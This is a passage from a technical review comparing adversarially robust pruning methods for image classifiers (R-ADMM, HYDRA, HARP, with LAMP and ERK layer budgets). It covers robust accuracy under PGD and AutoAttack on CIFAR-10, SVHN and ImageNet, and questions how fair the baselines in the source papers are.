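At 99% sparsity, R-ADMM loses 7.7 points of robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and 9.9 on VGG-16. At 99.9%, where roughly 11,000 and 15,000 weights remain, its robust accuracy is not far above the 10% that a constant answer would score. HARP's networks have the same number of weights and about twice the robust accuracy, so too little capacity can't be the main reason for R-ADMM's low scores. HYDRA also does badly at 99.9%, so the problem isn't specific to ADMM.

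A more robust starting network didn't help R-ADMM. Zhao and Wressnegger also trained networks with TRADES, which penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and altered images. The dense ResNet-18 trained this way had 49.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, four points more than with PGD training. After R-ADMM removed 99% of the weights, it had 36.69%, one point less than the PGD-trained network pruned the same way. With HYDRA, the TRADES-trained network was still about a point more robust than the PGD-trained one after pruning, but with HARP it had no advantage.

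On SVHN, R-ADMM failed completely at 99.9% sparsity. With PGD training, both networks scored exactly 10.00% in every run, on clean images and under every attack. This is chance level, because the SVHN figures are balanced accuracies, averaged over the ten digits. HYDRA's VGG-16 was hardly better, with 11.99% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while HARP's scored 32.47% under the attack and 80.29% on clean images.

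On ImageNet, pruning hurts accuracy at a much lower sparsity. The dense ResNet-50 had 60.25% clean accuracy and 28.79% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. With 90% of the weights removed, R-ADMM had 35.26% clean and 11.01% robust accuracy, HYDRA had 49.44% and 19.88%, and HARP had 55.21% and 22.57%. At 99% sparsity, robust accuracy was 3.69% for R-ADMM and 10.09% for HYDRA. HYDRA's result was within one percentage point of R-ADMM's at 90% sparsity, with a tenth as many weights.

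### How Zhao and Wressnegger ran R-ADMM

On the small datasets, R-ADMM again had more training than HYDRA and HARP, with 300 total epochs compared to their 220. All three methods started from the same dense networks.

Zhao and Wressnegger may have tuned R-ADMM less than HARP. They compared several step sizes for HARP's $\gamma$ before choosing one, but they don't report R-ADMM's penalty parameter $\rho$ or any search for a good value, even at 99.9% sparsity.

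The R-ADMM baseline was at least stronger than in the HYDRA paper. At 99% sparsity, its clean accuracy was 71.4% on ResNet-18 and 62.3% on VGG-16, compared with 58.7% and 55.2% in the HYDRA paper. HYDRA's clean accuracy also rose, by 6.5 and 7.4 points. On ResNet-18, where R-ADMM improved more than HYDRA, HYDRA's lead in robust accuracy shrank from 5.5 points to 3.5, which suggests that some of the original lead came from a weak run of R-ADMM. However, the two papers used PGD attacks of different strength, so the leads aren't exactly comparable.

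For ImageNet, Zhao and Wressnegger cut HARP's pruning stage to five epochs and its fine-tuning to 25. They used a form of adversarial training that takes less compute and reuses each batch four times. They don't give the length of R-ADMM's pruning stage. If it was very short, R-ADMM may have produced little more than the magnitude mask.

### Why uniform budgets starve small layers

R-ADMM and HYDRA both remove the same share of weights from every layer, but the layers of VGG-16 differ widely in size. The input layer has 1,728 weights (64 filters, each with nine weights for each of three colour channels), while each of the five largest layers has 2,359,296.

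At 99% sparsity, a uniform budget leaves the input layer 17 weights, so at least 47 of its 64 filters are empty and carry no information about the image. This also wastes weights in later layers. The second layer, for example, keeps 369 weights, but if they are spread evenly over its 64 input channels, about 270 of them read from empty filters and do nothing.

At 99.9% sparsity, the input layer keeps one or two weights and the second layer keeps 37. Suppose those 37 fell on random channels. If two input filters still had a weight, there would be about a 30% chance that the second layer missed both, and if only one did, the chance of missing it would be more than half. After such a miss, no information about the image would get past the second layer. R-ADMM trains the layers together, so the weights it keeps aren't random, but nothing forces neighbouring layers to keep matching channels. ResNet-18's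 input layer is the same size, but its shortcuts give the signal more ways through the later layers.

*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) calls the extreme case layer collapse, in which a method removes every weight from one layer while others still have weights to remove. In principle, a network avoids this as long as every layer keeps one weight, which would allow the 16-layer VGG-16 to be compressed by a factor of almost a million, whereas 99.9% sparsity is compression by a factor of only 1,000. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of intrusion-detection networks, points out that removing the same fraction of weights from every layer pushes the smallest layer towards collapse first.

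Zhao and Wressnegger also tested BCS-P, which can vary its layer budgets but ended up with nearly uniform ones. At 99.9% sparsity on CIFAR-10, it kept only two of the 1,728 weights in VGG-16's input layer, and the network's accuracy fell to chance. When they started BCS-P from uneven budgets instead, it reached 43.77% clean accuracy and 30.34% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. They don't report the number of input weights R-ADMM kept, but its uniform budget makes that layer just as sparse.

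At 99% sparsity, an unpruned input layer would make up only about 1% of the weights that VGG-16 keeps. Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) left the first layer dense for this reason in *Rigging the Lottery*, even when they pruned all the other layers uniformly.

### Two ready-made rules: ERK and LAMP

Evci and colleagues also describe a rule for uneven budgets, the Erdős–Rényi-kernel rule (ERK). Take a convolutional layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ input channels, $n_{\text{out}}$ filters and kernels of width $w$ and height $h$. ERK sets its density to

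$$d=c\,\frac{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}+w+h}{n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}\,w\,h},$$

up to a maximum of 1, with the same constant $c$ for every layer, chosen to meet the overall sparsity target. The denominator is the number of weights in the layer, so the number it keeps is proportional to the sum in the numerator. A layer's size grows with the product of its dimensions and its budget only with their sum, which leaves large layers sparser than small ones.

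The sum is 73 for VGG-16's input layer and 1,030 for each of the largest layers. At 99% sparsity, the input layer therefore keeps more than 1,000 of its 1,728 weights instead of 17, and each of the largest layers keeps roughly 15,000 instead of 23,600. ERK depends only on the network's shape, so it gives the same budgets whether or not the network is robust.

Layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning (LAMP), by Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, does look at the weights. It sorts the weights of each layer from smallest to largest and gives the weight in position $u$ the score

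$$\text{score}(u)=\frac{W_u^2}{\sum_{v\ge u}W_v^2}.$$

LAMP scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of that weight and all larger ones in the same layer. It then ranks the scores across the whole network and keeps the weights with the highest scores.

For example, a layer with weights 1, 2 and 3 gets the scores 1/14, 4/13 and 1. A layer with weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets the same scores, although ranking by plain magnitude across both layers would remove the second layer's weights first. The largest weight in any layer always scores 1, so in practice LAMP never empties a layer. It also favours small layers. If all the weights in a layer had the same magnitude, the last 100 to survive would have scores from 1/100 to 1, however many weights the layer started with. Such layers would all keep the same number of weights, and a small layer might keep every one.

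LAMP's score comes from a bound on how much pruning can change the network's output. When pruning one layer, the worst-case change is at most proportional to the size of the removed weights divided by the size of all the layer's weights, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. LAMP repeatedly removes the weight that increases this ratio least. The derivation does not consider adversarial examples, so it was an open question whether the resulting layer budgets would suit robust networks.

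### R-ADMM with uneven budgets

Zhao and Wressnegger ran R-ADMM and HYDRA with layer budgets from ERK and LAMP, but kept each method's own way of choosing weights within a layer. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The uniform HYDRA figures come from the paper's main results.

| Network | Sparsity | R-ADMM, uniform | R-ADMM, ERK | R-ADMM, LAMP | HYDRA, uniform | HYDRA, ERK | HYDRA, LAMP |
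|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 42.31 | 48.38 | 48.28 | 45.84 | 49.17 | 50.07 |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 37.54 | 43.30 | 46.39 | 41.47 | 45.05 | 47.96 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 20.62 | 33.06 | 34.05 | 26.33 | 35.09 | 35.91 |
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 17.46 | 29.11 | 32.39 | 20.58 | 34.32 | 36.01 |

At 99% sparsity, LAMP's budgets raise R-ADMM's robust accuracy by 6.0 points on ResNet-18 and 8.9 on VGG-16. Clean accuracy rises more, from 71.4% to 80.6% and from 62.3% to 74.4%. R-ADMM then comes within two points of the dense networks' robust accuracy, which was 50.05% and 47.60% under the same attack. It also beats HYDRA with uniform budgets by 2.4 and 4.9 points, so at this sparsity the number of weights each layer keeps matters more than which of the two methods picks them.

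HYDRA gains less from LAMP than R-ADMM does, so its lead shrinks from 3.5 to 1.8 points on ResNet-18 and from 3.9 to 1.6 on VGG-16. Uniform budgets therefore accounted for about half or more of the lead that seemed to count against pruning by magnitude. Learned scores may cope better with a layer left with very few weights, as they did on MobileNet-v2. The remaining lead could be partly noise, because HYDRA's results with uniform budgets varied by about a point between runs, and Zhao and Wressnegger give no spread for the LAMP versions.

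The pattern is less consistent at 99.9% sparsity. Uneven budgets substantially improve both methods, adding 13 to 15 points to R-ADMM's robust accuracy. HYDRA's lead over R-ADMM shrinks from 5.7 to 1.9 points on ResNet-18 but grows slightly on VGG-16, from 3.1 to 3.6. With uniform budgets, the accuracy of both VGG-16 networks was so close to chance that neither could lead by much.

HARP also beat R-ADMM with LAMP by about two points at 99% sparsity, compared with 8 and 11 points when R-ADMM had uniform budgets, so its advantage at this sparsity mostly comes from layer budgets. Zhao and Wressnegger's own breakdown of HARP supports this. On VGG-16, learning only the budgets, with each layer's weights still ranked by magnitude, gave 46.74% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 39.80% for learning only the scores with uniform budgets.

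The version with learned budgets and a magnitude ranking, which did not use ADMM, scored about the same as R-ADMM plus LAMP on VGG-16 (46.74% against 46.39%) and 1.6 points lower on ResNet-18 (46.64% against 48.28%). The comparison is rough because the two used different budgets, but it makes a large benefit from ADMM unlikely.

The same breakdown at 99.9% sparsity is hard to believe. With uniform budgets, the scores-only version is nearly the same method as HYDRA, yet its clean accuracy on ResNet-18 was 57.66%, compared with 34.55% for HYDRA. The 57.66% figure is almost identical to the 57.07% for HYDRA with LAMP's budgets, so the scores-only runs may not have used uniform budgets.

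### Heracles: budgets found by reinforcement learning

*Non-Uniform Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao, Königl and Wressnegger, 2022), an earlier study from the same group, tried uneven budgets with R-ADMM and found much smaller gains when pruning individual weights. Its method, Heracles, searches for budgets by trial and error. A reinforcement learning agent goes through the network layer by layer and chooses each layer's density from features such as the layer's size and the number of weights already removed. Heracles then prunes each layer by magnitude and rewards the agent with the sum of clean and robust accuracy on held-out training images. After 100 random attempts and 300 guided ones, R-ADMM or HYDRA uses the best budgets found.

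At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, these budgets raised R-ADMM's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 from 31.10% to 33.02% on VGG-16 and from 40.35% to 40.80% on ResNet-18. Both gains are within about two standard deviations of the repeated runs. Clean accuracy on ResNet-18 fell by four points. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the best budgets for weight pruning are often close to uniform, but the LAMP results a year later contradict this.

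The search is a likelier explanation. The agent is rewarded before any fine-tuning, and a network that has just had 99% of its weights removed by magnitude pruning scores close to chance under almost any budget. The agent therefore had very little to learn from, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that pruning this severe hindered its exploration. ERK and LAMP avoid this problem because they never measure accuracy.

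When R-ADMM pruned VGG-16 to 99% sparsity on SVHN, using the uneven budgets found by the search raised robust accuracy under the same attack from 24.34% to 47.58%. But WideResNet-28-4 collapsed to 10% with both even and uneven budgets.

R-ADMM's results also depend heavily on who runs it and how. With uniform budgets at 99% sparsity, a VGG-16 pruned with R-ADMM had a clean accuracy of 47.4% in the Heracles paper, 55.2% in the HYDRA paper and 62.3% in the HARP paper. That 15-point range is wider than HYDRA's lead over R-ADMM in clean accuracy on VGG-16 in either the HYDRA or the HARP paper. Differences in the dense networks explain some of the range, as the one in the Heracles paper started about four points lower.

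Heracles and R-ADMM both work better for channel pruning. With a tenth of the channels left, R-ADMM's VGG-16 improved from 32.65% to 41.38% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD. In this test, HYDRA with uniform budgets fell to chance on all three networks, while R-ADMM kept between 32% and 38%. In the HARP paper, R-ADMM was about as good as HARP at pruning channels until only a quarter of the computation remained, while HYDRA was much worse with half remaining. These results add to the evidence that ADMM is most useful for removing whole channels or filters.

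### Where the case for uneven budgets is weaker

The tests with ERK and LAMP measured robustness only with ten-step PGD. Using AutoAttack instead probably wouldn't change the outcome on CIFAR-10. At 99% sparsity with PGD training, switching to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 4.7 to 6.1 points for R-ADMM, HYDRA and HARP, and LAMP's gains are larger than the differences between those drops.

On SVHN, HARP's ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity led HYDRA's by 6.7 points under ten-step PGD at 8/255 (57.21% against 50.56%) but was slightly behind under AutoAttack (42.07% against 42.40%). With TRADES training, an 8.7-point lead under PGD became a 4.3-point deficit under AutoAttack. A method with uneven layer budgets can therefore look much more robust under PGD than it is.

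Later AutoAttack results compare HARP with HYDRA but don't cover R-ADMM. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which shares both of HARP's authors, repeated the pruning of TRADES-trained networks on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-18, under AutoAttack at 8/255, HARP's robust accuracy was 1.3 points higher than HYDRA's with 80% of the weights removed, 2.7 points higher at 90%, 5.3 at 95% and 6.1 at 99%. The advantage of uneven budgets seems real in this setting and seems to grow with sparsity.

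On ImageNet, both ready-made rules for uneven budgets, ERK and LAMP, lowered robust accuracy compared with uniform budgets. ResNet-50 pruned by HYDRA to 90% sparsity had 19.76% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 with uniform budgets, 17.42% with ERK and 16.95% with LAMP. At 99% sparsity, the figures were 10.01%, 8.64% and 7.78%. HARP's learned budgets, which are also uneven, gave 22.57% at 90% sparsity and 11.24% at 99%.

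The last layer may be the cause. It separates 1,000 classes, so it has about two million weights, and a rule that leaves every layer with a similar number of weights prunes it severely. HARP kept more of the last layer and of the early layers. A common rule of thumb for ordinary networks is also to keep at least a fifth of the last layer.

Zhao and Wressnegger did not try ERK or LAMP with R-ADMM on ImageNet, so uniform budgets may not be the reason for its poor results there. At 90% sparsity, Heracles's budgets raised R-ADMM's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 only from 14.89% to 15.89%, while HYDRA had 23.25% with uniform budgets.

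## Re-evaluation under AutoAttack: ADMM against plain magnitude pruning

The HYDRA and HARP papers mainly compare R-ADMM with methods that learn which weights to keep, so they provide little evidence on whether it beats removing the smallest weights. Piras et al. (2025) tested R-ADMM and magnitude pruning under AutoAttack in the journal version of the survey *Adversarial Pruning*. On CIFAR-10, R-ADMM was about four to seven points more robust than plain magnitude pruning. Giving magnitude pruning LAMP's uneven layer budgets closed most of that gap. There are also signs that the magnitude-pruned networks were undertrained, which would exaggerate R-ADMM's advantage.

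### The benchmark and R-ADMM's place in it

Piras et al. got the code working for 11 of the 26 methods in the survey. They used these 11 to prune ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, removing 90%, 95% or 99% of the individual weights. For methods that can prune filters, they also tested pruning ratios of 50%, 75% and 90%. They ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test sets. ATMC is not among the 26 methods.

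The survey classes R-ADMM as pruning after training. This label fits the three-stage reading of the 2019 paper better than "concurrent" does. Before pruning, R-ADMM's CIFAR-10 networks had robust accuracies of 44.42% (ResNet-18) and 41.59% (VGG-16).

R-ADMM's benchmark scores are fairly reliable, because at 99% sparsity they are within a point of those Zhao and Wressnegger measured under AutoAttack.

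Among the ten methods for pruning individual weights on CIFAR-10, R-ADMM came fourth on ResNet-18 and sixth on VGG-16 at every sparsity. Only HARP and FlyingBird stayed above 40% accuracy under AutoAttack at 99% sparsity, and both optimize how many weights each layer keeps.

### How much PGD had overstated

The survey lists R-ADMM's originally reported robust accuracy under PGD as 47.00% for a ResNet-18 with 93.75% of its weights removed. Piras et al. measured 43.68% under AutoAttack with 90% removed. A network that keeps more weights should be at least as robust, so the 3.3-point gap probably understates the effect of switching from PGD to the stronger AutoAttack. The gap for VGG-16 is 5.1 points (45.00% under PGD and 39.92% under AutoAttack).

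These gaps are only rough because the older figures are whole numbers, probably read off a plot. For filter pruning on ResNet-18, the survey quotes 45% and 44% with half and three quarters of the filters removed, but the figures in Ye and colleagues' tables are 48.00% and 47.19%. With those figures, the gaps between PGD and AutoAttack are 5.3 and 6.4 points instead of 2.3 and 3.2.

The benchmark also uses newly trained networks, so training differences may explain part of each gap. Pruning is probably not the cause, because the dense networks also differ by 4.9 points. The original dense ResNet-18 had 49.31% accuracy under PGD, and the benchmark's had 44.42% under AutoAttack.

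*Samples on Thin Ice* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, comes closer to testing the same networks under both attacks. It used a heavier version of AutoAttack, with more restarts and additional untargeted attacks, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and compared the results with scores from the original papers or, where a paper had none, from the method's own code. The R-ADMM paper has no tables for these sparsities, so its older scores presumably come from the code. All accuracies are in per cent, presumably at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Two of the drops printed in the study don't match its accuracies, so the last column is recalculated.

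| Method | Network | Sparsity | Older score | AutoAttack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-ADMM | ResNet-18 | 90% | 43.37 | 44.07 | −0.70 |
| R-ADMM | ResNet-18 | 95% | 44.17 | 43.00 | 1.17 |
| R-ADMM | VGG-16 | 90% | 43.56 | 40.50 | 3.06 |
| R-ADMM | VGG-16 | 95% | 43.96 | 38.20 | 5.76 |
| ATMC | ResNet-18 | 90% | 41.83 | 36.90 | 4.93 |
| ATMC | ResNet-18 | 95% | 42.75 | 35.70 | 7.05 |
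| ATMC | ResNet-34 | 90% | 43.78 | 38.20 | 5.58 |
| ATMC | ResNet-34 | 95% | 43.24 | 36.30 | 6.94 |

The slight rise for R-ADMM's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity is surely noise, since the standard error on 1,000 images is about 1.6 points. The drops for VGG-16 are too large to be noise. PGD therefore overstated R-ADMM's robustness by roughly zero to almost six points, depending on the network and the sparsity. R-ADMM's largest lead over prune-then-fine-tune in the 2019 appendix was 1.8 points, measured with PGD alone.

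ATMC's ResNet-18 was about seven points less robust than R-ADMM's at both sparsities, but its clean accuracy was about four points higher. The training attack may explain this. ATMC's default perturbation limit is 4/255, and a network trained against smaller perturbations would typically gain clean accuracy and lose robustness at 8/255. If the ATMC networks were trained with that default, the comparison is unfair to ATMC.

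Piras and colleagues also looked at which unmodified images a network gets wrong after pruning. R-ADMM's ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity had almost the same clean accuracy as its dense version, but it misclassified 4.5% of the test images that the dense network had got right and corrected another 4.6%. The newly misclassified images were mostly near the dense network's decision boundary. A randomly chosen image from this group was closer to the boundary than a randomly chosen image that was still classified correctly about 89% of the time.

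At the same sparsity, pruning changed fewer of the predictions of HYDRA's VGG-16, with 4.9% becoming wrong and 1.1% becoming right, compared with 6.0% and 4.0% for R-ADMM's. R-ADMM might change more predictions because it keeps training the weights while it prunes. However, HYDRA's reported scores match those of its networks trained with additional images, so the two networks already differed before pruning.

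### R-ADMM against magnitude pruning

The table compares R-ADMM with plain magnitude pruning and with magnitude pruning that uses LAMP to set how many weights each layer keeps. It gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Network | Sparsity | R-ADMM | Magnitude | Magnitude with LAMP | R-ADMM's lead over magnitude | R-ADMM's lead over LAMP | R-ADMM's loss from dense |
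|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 43.68 | 39.69 | 42.19 | 3.99 | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 42.56 | 37.57 | 39.94 | 4.99 | 2.62 | 1.86 |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 37.21 | 30.04 | 36.98 | 7.17 | 0.23 | 7.21 |
| VGG-16 | 90% | 39.92 | 35.54 | 40.12 | 4.38 | −0.20 | 1.67 |
| VGG-16 | 95% | 38.44 | 32.47 | 37.81 | 5.97 | 0.63 | 3.15 |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 31.30 | 27.52 | 33.07 | 3.78 | −1.77 | 10.29 |

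R-ADMM keeps nearly all of its dense network's robustness at 90% sparsity and most of it at 95%. Robustness drops steeply between 95% and 99%, as it did in the HYDRA paper.

R-ADMM's lead over plain magnitude pruning averages 5.0 points, far more than the 0.7 points in the 2019 appendix. Its average lead over magnitude pruning with LAMP is only 0.5 points, and it is behind in two of the six cases. LAMP takes almost no compute, while R-ADMM needs many extra epochs of adversarial training. Piras et al. conclude that a rule that takes little compute and lets the pruning rate vary across layers can often beat a complex pruning method.

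Piras and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.1 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in the *S2AP* experiments, so the smaller differences in the LAMP column mean little. A lead of four to seven points over plain magnitude pruning is well above that range.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of ADMM, however. R-ADMM uses uniform budgets, so the LAMP column changes both the pruning method and the layer budgets. The missing test is R-ADMM with LAMP's budgets under AutoAttack. Zhao and Wressnegger found that, at 99% sparsity under ten-step PGD, those budgets added 6.0 points to R-ADMM on ResNet-18 and 8.9 on VGG-16. If the gains were similar under AutoAttack, R-ADMM with LAMP would reach about 43% and 40%, six or seven points above magnitude pruning with the same budgets.

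For magnitude pruning, the benchmark also reports only robust accuracy, so it can't be used to check the 2019 appendix's finding that ADMM's advantage was larger in clean accuracy than in robust accuracy.

### Was the magnitude baseline well trained?

R-ADMM's five-point average lead is strong evidence for ADMM only if both methods started from the same dense networks and trained for equally long. The benchmark's results section lists the dense networks behind R-ADMM and four other methods, but not those behind the magnitude-pruned networks, and it doesn't give the length of the magnitude-pruned networks' fine-tuning. Among the listed dense ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 43.50% to 49.48%, a wider spread than R-ADMM's average lead.

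The magnitude-pruned VGG-16 lost 6.1 points at 90% sparsity if it started from R-ADMM's dense network, or 9.6 if it started from HARP's. When Sehwag and colleagues did the same kind of pruning at that sparsity, VGG-16 lost only 3.5 points in their 2019 paper and 3.1 in the HYDRA paper, both measured with PGD. If the magnitude-pruned network had lost that little from R-ADMM's dense network, R-ADMM's lead at 90% sparsity would fall from 4.4 points to less than two.

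The LAMP results look low as well. In Zhao and Wressnegger's breakdown of HARP, a VGG-16 pruned to 99% sparsity by magnitude with learned layer budgets had 46.74% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. Switching to AutoAttack lowered their other networks' scores by about five or six points, so this one would probably have scored around 41%. The benchmark's VGG-16 with LAMP scored 33.07%, even though R-ADMM's dense VGG-16 was about as robust in both studies. Learned budgets are somewhat better than LAMP's, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points. Most likely, the benchmark's magnitude-pruned networks got less adversarial fine-tuning or started from weaker dense networks.

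Fine-tuning can matter more than the choice of mask. S2AP is an add-on for methods with learned importance scores, such as HYDRA. Before each update, it shifts the scores in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss, so that the final mask depends less on small differences between scores. With VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, HYDRA's mask alone gave 20.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the S2AP version gave 29.7%. Fine-tuning raised these to 33.2% and 34.1%, which reduced the gap from 9.2 points to 0.9, although Piras and colleagues used a stronger form of fine-tuning for the S2AP version.

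ADMM's advantage in choosing weights could shrink in the same way if magnitude pruning were followed by enough fine-tuning. Some evidence against this is that R-ADMM's 3.8-point lead in the benchmark, at 99% sparsity on VGG-16, is close to the three or four points estimated from a rough comparison through HYDRA's results. But R-ADMM also had more training than the magnitude baseline in the HYDRA experiments, so both estimates could be too high for the same reason.

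Measuring how much ADMM itself adds would require pruning the same dense network with both methods, using the same layer budgets and the same number of additional epochs. Until then, the five-point lead is best read as an upper estimate of ADMM's contribution at these sparsities.

### Filter pruning

The benchmark has no magnitude-pruning baseline for filters, so the 2019 appendix remains the most direct comparison for filter pruning. The benchmark does include HARP and TwinRep, which ranks weights across the whole network instead of layer by layer. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, both in per cent on CIFAR-10.

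| Network | Pruning ratio | R-ADMM | HARP | TwinRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50% | 79.27 / 42.68 | 77.38 / 42.73 | 79.90 / 45.58 |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 78.81 / 40.79 | 80.06 / 42.09 | 79.37 / 45.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 70.53 / 37.30 | 77.88 / 41.59 | 78.41 / 44.30 |
| VGG-16 | 50% | 74.58 / 39.67 | 76.70 / 40.01 | 77.65 / 43.13 |
| VGG-16 | 75% | 70.51 / 37.74 | 73.61 / 39.14 | 77.58 / 42.77 |
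| VGG-16 | 90% | 58.58 / 31.79 | 66.45 / 35.62 | 76.26 / 42.14 |

R-ADMM is level with HARP at 50% and about four points less robust at 90%. HARP's dense networks were already more robust, by 5.1 points on ResNet-18 and 3.5 on VGG-16. Relative to its own dense networks, R-ADMM loses 7.1 points on ResNet-18 and 9.8 on VGG-16 at 90%, about the same as HARP's losses of 7.9 and 9.5. This supports the earlier signs that R-ADMM holds up better at filter pruning than at pruning individual weights. TwinRep is much better than either method, beating R-ADMM by seven points on ResNet-18 and ten on VGG-16 at the highest ratio.

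R-ADMM scores almost the same for filter pruning at 90% as for pruning individual weights at 99%, where clean and robust accuracy were 71.17% and 37.21% on ResNet-18 and 57.69% and 31.30% on VGG-16. If 90% refers to the share of filters removed, this makes sense, because about 1% of the weights would remain in both cases. Filter pruning would then reduce accuracy very little compared with pruning individual weights to the same number. If 90% refers to the share of weights, filter pruning lowers R-ADMM's robust accuracy by 6.4 points on ResNet-18 and 8.1 on VGG-16.

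### PwoA falls faster than R-ADMM

PwoA also prunes with ADMM, but it trains on clean images to imitate a robust dense network. Piras et al. used HARP's dense networks as the teachers. Each cell again gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Sparsity | R-ADMM | PwoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0% (dense) | 79.06 / 44.42 | 81.30 / 49.48 |
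| ResNet-18 | 90% | 80.54 / 43.68 | 83.29 / 45.35 |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 79.33 / 42.56 | 82.58 / 41.25 |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 71.17 / 37.21 | 76.33 / 28.95 |
| VGG-16 | 0% (dense) | 74.65 / 41.59 | 80.18 / 45.09 |
| VGG-16 | 90% | 74.76 / 39.92 | 67.50 / 30.49 |
| VGG-16 | 95% | 72.67 / 38.44 | 65.85 / 26.39 |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 57.69 / 31.30 | 58.36 / 15.43 |

On ResNet-18, PwoA's robust accuracy falls from 45.35% at 90% sparsity to 28.95% at 99%, while its clean accuracy stays above R-ADMM's throughout. The pruned network can still reproduce the dense network's outputs on clean images fairly well, but that no longer protects it from attack. At 99% sparsity, even magnitude pruning without LAMP has a robust accuracy about one percentage point higher than PwoA's.

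PwoA already did badly on VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, losing 14.6 points of robust accuracy and 12.7 of clean accuracy. Jian and colleagues developed it on a LeNet and residual networks, so its settings may not suit VGG-16. PwoA was also weak when Piras et al. pruned filters. At a ratio of 90%, it had 28.56% robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and 18.39% on VGG-16, compared with R-ADMM's 37.30% and 31.79%. Since both methods use ADMM with uniform layer budgets, the training loss, and possibly the settings that go with it, must account for most of the difference at high sparsity.

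### Trouble on SVHN

R-ADMM's code didn't support SVHN, so Piras et al. extended it. They report occasional trouble fitting the networks, and their benchmark has no SVHN results for R-ADMM on ResNet-18 or for R-ADMM filter pruning on either network. The dense ResNet-18 trained normally, with 84.90% clean accuracy and 41.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so the trouble probably arose during ADMM or the retraining after it.

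R-ADMM did produce results for VGG-16 on SVHN, but clean accuracy was erratic. It was 62.25%, 52.24% and 64.91% at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity, down from 78.99% for the dense network. Clean accuracy shouldn't be higher at 99% sparsity than at 95%, so at least the 95% run seems to have trained badly. Robust accuracy was much closer to HYDRA's. At 44.40%, 42.99% and 37.91%, it was only one to three points lower, while clean accuracy was 16 to 36 points lower. R-ADMM would therefore seem to work well on SVHN if judged by robust accuracy alone.

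Other methods had similar trouble. MAD also has gaps in the SVHN results, and the method labelled Li20 fell to 13.09% robust accuracy on ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity. Piras et al. had to adapt several of the programs to SVHN and base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10. Still, R-ADMM had already collapsed on SVHN in both the Heracles and HARP experiments, so its problems there are not limited to one group's code.

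### Newer AutoAttack results

The main experiments in *S2AP*, from October 2025, cover HARP and HYDRA but no ADMM method, since S2AP works only with learned importance scores. Their HYDRA results can still be compared with R-ADMM's. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, HYDRA had 38.80% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in the benchmark but 36.10% in the S2AP runs, which used TRADES training. R-ADMM's 37.21% is between the two. R-ADMM was also within half a point of HYDRA at 90% and 95% sparsity in the benchmark, so the two methods perform about equally on this network.

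On VGG-16, HYDRA's lead is more consistent, at about four points for all three sparsities in the benchmark. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA scored 33.24% in the new runs, still about two points above R-ADMM's benchmark score.

These rankings all apply to a single perturbation limit. Piras et al. also searched for the smallest perturbation that makes each network misclassify an input, and plotted robust accuracy against perturbation size for HARP, HYDRA and FlyingBird. HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird usually led only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA led against larger ones. R-ADMM's rank could also change at other limits.
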